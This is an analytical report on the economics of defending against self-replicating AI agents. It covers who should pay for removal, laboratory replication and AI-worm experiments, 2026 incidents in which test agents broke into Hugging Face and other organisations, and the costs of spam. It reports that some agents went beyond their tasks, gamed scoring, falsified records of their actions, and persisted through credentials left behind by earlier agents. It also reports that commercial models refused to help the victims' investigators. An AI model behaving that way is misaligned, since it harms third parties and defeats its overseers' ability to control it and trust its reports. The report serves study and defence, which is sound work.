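Some protection only sends the attacker to somebody else. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a thief who picks one of ten houses at random, so each has a 10% chance of being burgled. If one owner puts up a sign advertising an alarm, the risk to that house falls to zero and the risk to each of the others rises to 11%. The sign protects its owner but doesn't reduce the number of burglaries.

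Hidden protection can also benefit people who don't buy it. Lojack is a device that helps to recover stolen cars, and thieves cannot tell which cars have it. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more Lojack was up to 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought it. People may spend too much on visible alarms, because these protect buyers partly by shifting risk to their neighbours.

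A cloud company that demands identity documents is like the house with the sign, because rogue agents would rent from a less careful company instead. Their replication rate would hardly change while cheap servers remained available there. If most companies adopted the same checks, the remaining servers would become scarce or expensive, and the rate would fall. Decoy servers, which look like ordinary machines and record whatever breaks into them, are closer to Lojack. An agent that could not recognise them would risk exposure on any server it broke into, and defenders could use what they learned to remove other copies.

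Companies probably favour security spending that diverts attacks elsewhere, because they can show customers that attacks on their own systems have fallen but earn little from a fall in attacks on everyone else.

### What each possible payer can see and stop

The party that pays first can often pass the cost on. If a government requires cloud companies to screen their customers, for example, the customers will pay higher prices. Who pays first still matters, because that party usually decides how much to spend and on what.

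**Infrastructure owners**, such as internet providers, can see how much data each connection carries and where it goes. A television box that uploads 60 gigabytes overnight would stand out, although encryption would hide the contents. The provider can disconnect the box, but then has to deal with an annoyed customer while most of the benefit goes to other networks. It could raise subscription prices to recover the cost, but might lose customers to cheaper rivals if it did so alone. Several countries have organised clean-ups through internet providers to get round this problem.

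**Cloud providers** know more about an agent that rents servers, including how it pays and how heavily it uses their processors. They can suspend its account, but they lose revenue if it was paying its bills. Screening would mean higher prices and identity checks for honest customers, who can't easily judge how well a provider does it. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, firms underinvest in security because clients cannot observe it. Either a minimum standard or making firms bear more of their clients' losses corrects this in the model. Only the standard would clearly help with rogue agents, because most of their victims are not the provider's clients.

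What **AI developers** can do, and how they can cover the cost, depends on how they distribute their models. A company that sells access to its model can cut off self-replicating agents that run through its API and add the cost of monitoring to its prices. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can act only before publication, and if it gives the model away, it has no price to raise. It would have to pay a charge on each release out of other income, and some developers would respond by publishing less.

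**Users** include households and organisations that deploy agents. Households see the least, can do little except unplug a device, and have nobody to pass the cost to. Organisations are better placed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, recommends limits on an agent's computing resources, total spending and number of copies. Such limits are cheap to set in advance, and the organisation can recover the cost from its customers. But they would do little once an agent had moved to servers the organisation did not control.

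**Governments** see little of this traffic directly, but they can impose the same standard on every company and seize criminal infrastructure. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of internet domains linked to one proxy company. Taxes can fund work that no company would fund alone, but careful and careless people alike have to pay them. Brookings, a US research institute, favours combining regulation, insurance and third-party inspections where firms' security depends on one another.

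The least-cost avoider therefore depends on the kind of agent. For an API-based replicator it is probably the company that runs the model, and for a weight-based replicator on rented servers it is the cloud provider. Agents on hijacked home devices are the hardest case, because the internet provider can find the devices but not repair them, and the owners have little reason to repair them.

### When there is no owner to bill

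A rogue agent has no owner to hold liable, but it may once have had one. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep running and copying themselves after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Nobody oversees these agents any more, but their actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. Charging that organisation could be sensible, because it could have prevented the problem at the lowest cost. However, it may be unable to stop the agents now, so somebody else would still have to remove them.

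Attribution also depends on identifying the agent. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer and that nobody can compel their operators to adopt one. A liability rule could then perversely charge only the organisations that labelled their agents. Reid and colleagues contrast agent credentials with website encryption, where a single free service, Let's Encrypt, made certificates almost universal. No organisation has both the authority and the funding to do the same for agents.

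In the invented example from the previous section, ten new agents a day led to $1 million of harm a day, so holding the people responsible liable for the full harm would mean a fine of about $100,000 per release. If investigators could trace only one release in four, the fine would have to be $400,000 to deter releases as strongly, and some of those people would be unable to pay. Seizing the agent's own money would be difficult if only the agent held the keys to its wallet.

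Even if investigators traced every release and everyone responsible paid, ten releases a day would bring in $1 million, against a daily burden of $3.39 million. The other $2.39 million pays for removal, and defenders would need almost as much with nine releases a day, so no single culprit is responsible for it. A levy on computing power or model access could cover it, but careful companies would pay as much as careless ones, so the levy would do little to prevent new releases.

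## Laboratory experiments on self-replicating AI agents

The size of the levy needed would depend on how fast agents copy themselves and how hard they are to remove. Laboratory tests offer evidence mainly on how fast they copy themselves. Experimenters build a closed network, start one agent on it and count the copies, which gives a rough idea of the replication rate b in the steady-state formula.

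### From separate skills to a complete cycle

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into four areas, in 2025: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up on new machines, and staying there. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families, and none requires a model to complete the whole sequence. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 families. AISI reported that models were good at renting computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

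Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 complete AI systems and reported in March 2025 that 11 of them could make a working copy of themselves. Those systems already had access to where they put the copy, so they didn't have to break in.

By the end of 2025, success rates in AISI's replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 countries, found in February 2026 that agents had persisted only in certain laboratory settings. Together, three later studies demonstrated the missing steps, with agents breaking into machines and setting up copies that went on to attack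 other machines. These studies also took place in laboratories, so they showed much more about what agents can do than about how long they would last outside the laboratory.

### Breaking in, copying and starting again

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 trials of the full self-replication sequence, run by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Each agent started on one server and was given the address of another, which ran a web application with a planted security hole. It had to find the hole, use it to take control of the second server, and install a language model there. A trial counted as a success only if the new model answered a request.

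Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 trials, or 6%. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 29 of 36, or 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 trials, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, or 33%. These figures exclude trials in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6's success rate to about 73% and GPT-5.4's to 15%. Refusals therefore offer some protection while a provider runs the model, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

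A bigger limitation of the 81% figure is that Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights, which stay on their providers' computers. In these trials they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model. Any copy that Opus made was therefore a copy of Qwen, which itself succeeded in only 9 of 47 trials (19%).

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a Palisade simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls this an upper limit. An 81% chance of success in each 45-minute round gives almost exactly that total, so Palisade seems to have assumed that every copy is as capable as Opus. If one Opus agent kept attacking at that rate while its Qwen copies succeeded 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours.

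The results for open-weight models are more relevant to a population of agents that no provider could switch off. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. It succeeded in 16 of 48 trials, the same rate as GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its trials, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31. Models are getting better at self-replication without getting bigger, and this kind of progress would weaken Thickstun's objection about hardware.

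Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could replicate. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a server in Canada, and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in turn, using a different vulnerability each time. The researchers then stopped it. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

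A 6% success rate may not do much to stop an agent from replicating. The agent would need about 17 attempts for each success, which would take less than a day if each attempt takes an hour and targets are plentiful. Scarce targets and quick removal would limit its spread more than the low success rate would, although the failed attempts would give defenders more chances to notice it.

### Running on stolen computing power

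A team led from the University of Toronto built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without help (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. Every machine had at least one real-world weakness. The worm started on a single computer, had no prior information about the network, and used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor.

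In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them. Some runs reached seven generations. Most attempts to take over a machine failed, usually because the model made mistakes in its code. But when one copy failed, others tried again, and they eventually took over many of the difficult machines.

Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on its victims' machines. Older worms also spread for free, but each carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few holes was enough to stop it. Tailoring an attack to a particular victim required skilled people, so attackers reserved it for valuable targets. A worm that tailors its attacks for free makes even a small clinic or a village school worth attacking. This fits botnet researcher Bailey's prediction that AI will change the economics of attack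 more than the kind of attack.

Patching would still help, but it would have to be faster. The researchers added three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. Using published descriptions of these weaknesses, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread through a hole that an update had fixed months earlier. If an agent can use a new hole within days, a company that updates its machines every few months would be exposed most of the time.

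The worm was also vulnerable because copies on cameras or ordinary office computers could not run the model and had to send requests to a machine with a suitable processor. Defenders who found and shut down all the hijacked processors would disable these copies too, and would have far fewer machines to search. Shutting down only some of the processors would not be enough, because Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to another when one stopped responding. Their main runs did not test this dependence, because a shared pool of processors handled every copy's requests. In separate trials with real processors attached, the worm set up its own model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

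Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. The researchers had expected it might tamper with any safeguard it could reach, so they placed their controls outside the virtual machines. Outside the lab, such a worm could also tamper with security software on a computer it infected. Defenders would then have to rely more on network monitoring, which would shift some of the work from device owners to internet and cloud providers.

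### Fitting a model onto cheap devices

Most devices on the internet lack a processor comparable to those in data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether an AI agent could replicate without one. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Their study consisted of separate tests, but press reports often conflated the results.

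In a test of computing power, the team linked 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them. No single box had enough memory to hold the model. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens, roughly a page of text, takes more than 20 minutes.

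In another test, on unfamiliar hardware, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of machine. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, adds that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. That is modest evidence for the adaptation that Qu and colleagues described.

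The replication test used eight emulated Android devices, each with a maintenance connection that required no password. Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the cycle without help. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte, and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, and that model could not have continued the process alone.

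Bailey told Engadget that "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because splitting a model across many devices is unlike what a worm or virus does. He also considered the break-in trivial and was not convinced that the study had shown AI taking over the work of adapting malicious software. People had already done that work for Mirai, a botnet that infected many kinds of router and camera in 2016.

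Only models too large for the devices could complete the cycle. Thickstun's objection therefore still held after the study, though perhaps not for long. Zhou and Freeman projected that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The devices are changing too, and TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions security cameras and video-conferencing equipment that now come with chips for running small models.

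### How much computing a botnet of televisions would provide

Anthropic also estimated what a replicator could do with a botnet the size of Kimwolf. According to Volný, the result was about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s, a processor common in AI data centres. Two million devices in groups of 15 would give about that many copies.

Forty H100s would cost only $2,400 to $3,840 a day to rent at the prices Air and colleagues quote, or two or three cents a day for each copy. TechRadar reports a suggestion that a worm could fund itself by selling its computing power, but copies on television boxes would earn almost nothing, though they could still do harm, as Kimwolf did without any AI.

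If replacing a box costs $40, as in the earlier example, defenders would spend $600 replacing all 15 boxes that run one copy, to remove computing power worth a few cents a day. Disconnecting one box might halt the copy more cheaply, but only until it found a substitute.

The same estimate suggests that protection would be worth most on expensive processors, because a single hijacked H100 would give a replicator as much computing power as 50,000 television boxes. Owners of such processors also have more reason to watch them than households have to watch a television. Anthropic warned that future replicators could target these processors, but its experiments did not show one spreading through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out.

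### Speed and visibility

The three studies suggest very different speeds. In Palisade's tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network because it queried its model hundreds of times for each target. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. According to Volný, setting up a model in their tests took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one.

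Even the slow ones might replicate faster than today's defenders could remove them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If copies survived for ten days on average, the removal rate would be 0.1 a day, and any population that doubled in less than about a week would keep growing. Households would probably take longer to notice than companies do.

But an agent that replicates by copying its model weights should be easier to spot than an average intruder. In Palisade's tests, each copy of the larger Qwen model required moving about 119 gigabytes. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks this much traffic would almost certainly expose the agent on a company network. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could look for large transfers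 and unusual processor use, but note that both are routine wherever people work with AI. A 119-gigabyte transfer at night would seem very odd at an accountancy firm but might attract no attention at an AI company, which is more likely to own the processors the agent needs.

An agent could make itself less conspicuous by slowing down. Suppose a copy took 30 days to send its 60-gigabyte model to the next machine. It would upload only two gigabytes a day, but its replication rate could not exceed 0.033 per day, so the number of copies would fall if defenders removed more than one in 30 each day. TechRadar reports that Anthropic regards this trade-off between stealth and speed as an advantage for defenders. That advantage would be smaller if new copies downloaded the model from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did without prompting. The website's operator could see the downloads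 but would have to distinguish them from those of ordinary users.

The Toronto worm was probably easier to detect than one built by a criminal would be. It left consistent traces, such as trying the same stolen passwords on one machine after another, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding them.

The worm's growth is also hard to extrapolate. At first it gained a steady three or so machines a day, whereas the simple model predicts that growth speeds up as copies increase. The network of 33 machines may be too small to show acceleration, and nobody has run the worm on one large enough to find out. If the steady pace held on a large network, the population would level off once removals matched the three new copies a day, and there would be no tipping point.

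### What the researchers made easier

O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to be far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. His objection applies to all three studies, though each simplified a different part of the problem.

| Study | Test network | What new copies ran on | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
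| Air and colleagues | Pairs of servers, and one chain of four | A Qwen model on the captured server | The address of each target and one easy hole in it |
| Guan and colleagues | 33 virtual machines | A shared pool of processors in the main runs | A weakness in every machine and ready-made tools for copying |
| Zhou and Freeman | Eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | An open connection to every device |

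The experiments' most important omission is probably the search for targets. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable processors, can be reached from the internet and are vulnerable enough to break into. How much this would slow an agent depends on how much work it takes to check each machine. Ordinary botnets check huge numbers of addresses with simple scripts, and an agent could use the same scripts. But if it had to reason about each machine for hours to learn that it was secure, the agent would spread very slowly through a network where only one machine in a hundred was vulnerable.

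Guan and colleagues found that their model often made errors when it tried to install the worm's software by itself. With ready-made tools that handled the routine steps, it copied the worm to 88% of the machines it had taken over. Because a person had to write those tools, the result is better evidence about a worm that somebody builds and releases than about an ordinary commercial agent that escapes its owner's control.

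Some choices made the agents look weaker than they could be. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune their software to it, and Guan and colleagues used a model published in 2025. The planted security holes were also of common types, and many home devices are no better protected than the emulated ones. Volný notes that some cheap television boxes ship with the same maintenance connection open. The simplifications therefore count more against predictions about well-run companies than against those about neglected home equipment, where Anthropic expects slow replicators to appear first.

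### Survival against people trying to remove them

In all three studies the removal rate was zero. Palisade's longest chain ran for less than three hours before the researchers ended it. The Toronto runs lasted a week, and Guan and colleagues treated the victim as someone who kept ordinary logs but never responded. They designed the worm so that surviving copies could retake a cleaned machine, but no defender cleaned one during the runs.

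Real botnets have met that kind of resistance. In December 2025 unknown parties took down Kimwolf's control addresses at least three times, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million Android TVs, Launches Large-Scale DDoS Attacks* (2025). The botnet's operators then had it look up its instructions through a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, which is much harder to take down. An agent without an owner would itself have to recognise that defenders were winning, work out a response and pass it to its other copies while those copies were disappearing.

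Anthropic's advice assumes that some agents would manage this. Its researchers want manufacturers to ship more secure devices and internet providers to quarantine homes with infected devices, which they say cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as also wanting people to "prepare to deal with a world where [the agents] are here to stay".

A direct test would need a large network of mostly secure machines, and defenders who removed copies and installed updates for months. Researchers could raise the removal rate in stages to find the rate at which the population died out, and see whether that rate changed as the agents adapted. They could also record the hours of work behind each removal. No published experiment has done this for even a month, so the effort needed to remove one more agent, on which much of the defensive burden depends,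 has not been measured.

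## Incidents with AI agents on the open internet in 2026

The laboratory networks had no defenders, so the studies could not measure how quickly people notice and remove an agent on a real system. Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence. As far as anyone has reported, none involved an agent that kept copies of itself running after its owner could no longer stop it.

| Incident | How long it lasted | Who noticed first | Who removed the agents | Who bore the cost |
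|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | About two days | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Malware that Claude uploaded to a public software library | About an hour online | The library's automatic defences | The same defences | Owners of the 15 systems that ran it |
| Claude's break-ins at other organisations | 10 to 34 hours per run | Anthropic, months later | Nobody, because the tests ended | The organisations and Anthropic |
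| A criminal campaign that hijacked AI systems | Still active when reported | Symantec, through a decoy server | Nobody, as far as is known | Owners of the hijacked systems |

### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep them away from the internet and one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that found an improvised message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it.

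Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 13 July it locked out the remaining agents, about two days after they had reached its production servers. That is much faster than the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intrusion. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually good tools, and hundreds of agents attacking at once are easier to spot than one. It was also lucky that many of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, had stopped running by early 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was.

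OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents most easily, took much longer to find out about the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the test, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. OpenAI reported that it did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

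The two companies made the connection because both investigations had found the same stolen credentials. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents they were. The victim of a truly rogue agent would have no owner to exchange findings with.

No single agent lasted long, but some of what the agents built outlasted them. The first message board dated from May. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* recounts that in early July OpenAI rebuilt the server that held the board after an outage, which wiped the board without OpenAI realising what it was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server. Shutting down every running agent may therefore not be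 enough. Leftover passwords and notes lower the true removal rate, just as failing to install security updates does.

The final clean-up took OpenAI more than a week and was entirely on computers it owned. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 file stores they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

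### What the attack cost

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS, a security training company whose former research chief helped write a review of the incident. Hugging Face's staff could not tell stray test code from real malicious software, so rebuilding was safer than checking each machine.

Hugging Face's investigators also lost time because the leading commercial AI models refused to analyse records of the attack. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim's investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the same open-weight model that later completed Anthropic's replication test, and ran it on its own servers. The refusals show how defensive measures can inconvenience legitimate users. They also complicate the case for restricting open-weight models, since defenders need those models too.

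OpenAI used about three million hours of processor time to investigate the attack. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, or roughly $6,000 to $21,000 for each agent that joined the attack. Stopping the agents cost almost nothing compared with working out what they had done. That work would probably cost at least as much for agents scattered across strangers' machines. Some of the processor time may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case using it delayed research.

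Recurring costs matter more than one-time costs when a burden is permanent. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced safeguards that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident. If other developers adopt similar safeguards, their customers will probably pay part of the cost of preventing reseeding.

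Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for security work across Hugging Face's community. The request was closer to a contribution to shared defence than to the bill described in The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed by 27 July.

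In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised security tools, training and technical support to help protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Open-source maintainers, who look after freely shared software, often without pay, are among the priority recipients (Crowdfund Insider, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Frontline Cyber Defense After Models Surface Zero-Day Flaws*). Better tools could save maintainers time, but they also find more flaws that somebody still has to fix. OpenAI can also withhold the money, so maintainers can't count on it as they could on a levy.

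### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environments.

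In one incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. Because PyPI checks uploads anyway, the removal probably took almost no extra work, and it protected everyone who might have installed the malware later. But 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems, and deleting the malware from PyPI did not undo that access.

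Anthropic managed to reach two of the three other affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July.

Even that search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August in test records it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic reported that the wider search found nothing else as serious. Only a company with complete records and a great deal of computing power can run a search on that scale. The organisations that Claude broke into had neither Anthropic's records nor any reason to look.

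The long delay did limited harm because none of these agents tried to copy itself elsewhere. A replicating agent could have kept copying itself during those months.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

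### Agents that criminals run

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which both wanted their agents to stop, criminals want theirs to keep running. Over the summer, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI system, and an attack agent called Skynet soon tried to hijack it. The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. It stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency and looked for more AI systems to take over. The owners of the hijacked systems paid for the computing and the use of commercial models.

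Symantec thought the agent's tools pointed to "a design meant to sustain itself", because each break-in could pay for the next. Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could earn enough to cover their costs, but an agent whose victims pay its costs needs to earn much less. Skynet still had human operators, so it was not rogue in the narrow sense. Arresting them might not have stopped it at once, though, because an agent that doesn't need approval can continue until it reaches its limit.

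Other security companies found similar activity on a small scale. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked the company's decoys between March and May. Potential targets include about 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries that run Ollama, a popular program for running AI models, according to a count cited by Sysdig.

The owners of these servers have more reason to act than the owners of infected television boxes. Someone whose stolen account runs up a large bill for a commercial model will soon notice and secure the account. But an owner who runs an open-weight model may notice only a slower machine and a slightly higher electricity bill, and could host an attacker for months.

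### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The companies' own accounts support both Misra's view that the agents did what their training had taught them and Guerrero-Saade's view that the Hugging Face break-in was negligence. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* likewise concluded that both companies' models had concentrated on their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

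Other evidence is harder to explain by carelessness alone. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, to get past a check that OpenAI's scoring system didn't include. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsified passages. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

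In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had said it believed that everything it attacked was simulated. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

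The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether an agent needs a goal of its own to count as rogue. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, which supports the case for better engineering. But if models tend to push past limits when a task is hard, every gap in that isolation becomes more dangerous, and developers will have to spend more to find the gaps before the models do.

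### What incident reports cannot show

People found most of these incidents by looking for them, often after someone else's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR, the research organisation where two of the three independent investigators work, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers and wants companies to track such cases systematically. METR's count depends on what developers notice and publish, so it leaves out any agent that nobody has recognised.

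Decoy servers avoid some of that dependence. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran decoys designed to tell AI agents from ordinary attack programs. In about three months they recorded 8.1 million attempted break-ins and identified eight possible AI agents. The count of eight is now old and was always a minimum, because a decoy detects only agents that try to break into it and fail to hide what they are. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but Symantec did not say how many attackers sent them or how many real systems Skynet had taken over.

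The records of known incidents also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the activity. Records of costs are even less complete. The figure for OpenAI's spending on processor time is an outside estimate, Hugging Face's disclosure did not include the cost of rebuilding, and small companies that never notice a break-in will not report their losses.

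Persistence is the largest gap. OpenAI's agents misused its systems on and off for about ten weeks, but they did not have to copy themselves to keep going because OpenAI kept starting new ones. In the steady-state formula, arrivals sustained that population without any contribution from replication. The activity ended once OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the models. It is still unknown how long agents would last if their owner could not do that.

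## Cost records of spam and ransomware

Nobody can switch off spam or ransomware either, and both have lasted long enough for economists and investigators to estimate what they cost. Spam became cheap to handle once a few large companies filtered it for everybody. Ransomware gangs took in less in 2025 than in 2021, but recovery has become more expensive for their victims, who each have to restore their own systems.

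### Where the $20 billion cost of spam comes from

Spam made up 80–90% of all email in the years up to 2012, and its share was just starting to fall, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar they earned cost other people about $100. The true ratio was probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States, while the revenue is worldwide.

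Most of the $20 billion was the value of readers' time, which *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* puts at $14–18 billion. Rao and Reiley multiplied the number of spam messages that got past filters by the cost of dealing with each one. They assumed that each message took five seconds of a reader's time and that the time was worth $25 an hour, an assumption that Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) questions. At those values each message costs about 3.5 cents, so $14–18 billion a year implies that 1.1–1.4 billion messages a day got through. If readers needed only one second per message, the total cost would fall to $5.6–8.8 billion, still at least 28 times what the senders earned.

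The remaining few billion dollars went on equipment and filtering. When four-fifths of mail is spam, a mail company handles five messages for each legitimate one. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) reports that spam required more than five times the server capacity that legitimate mail would have needed.

The revenue figure, which Digitopoly gives as around $300 million, is a rough estimate from the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations. Spammers could survive on so little revenue because sending a million messages cost only $20–50. Even if filters stopped 99% of those messages, the other 10,000 would waste about $350 of readers' time. Low returns also make the business fragile, and the article on Rao and Reiley's paper quotes an argument that raising spammers' costs could make many campaigns unprofitable.

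### How filtering moved to large mail companies

At first, recipients paid for most of the defence against spam. Allman, an email software developer, complained in *The Economics of Spam* (not the Rao and Reiley paper of the same title) that most filtering "hurts the people who are already being hurt the most". By the time a filter on the recipient's server rejected a message, the recipient had already paid to carry it across the network, write it to disk and read it back.

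A large webmail company can filter spam better than its customers can, because it sees the same message arrive in thousands of inboxes and each user who marks it as junk helps protect the rest. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton et al., 2012) suggested that companies such as Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners from spam, because it drove people to webmail services with good filters. Spam filtering had become close to one of Hirshleifer's best-shot problems, except that companies could profit from solving it.

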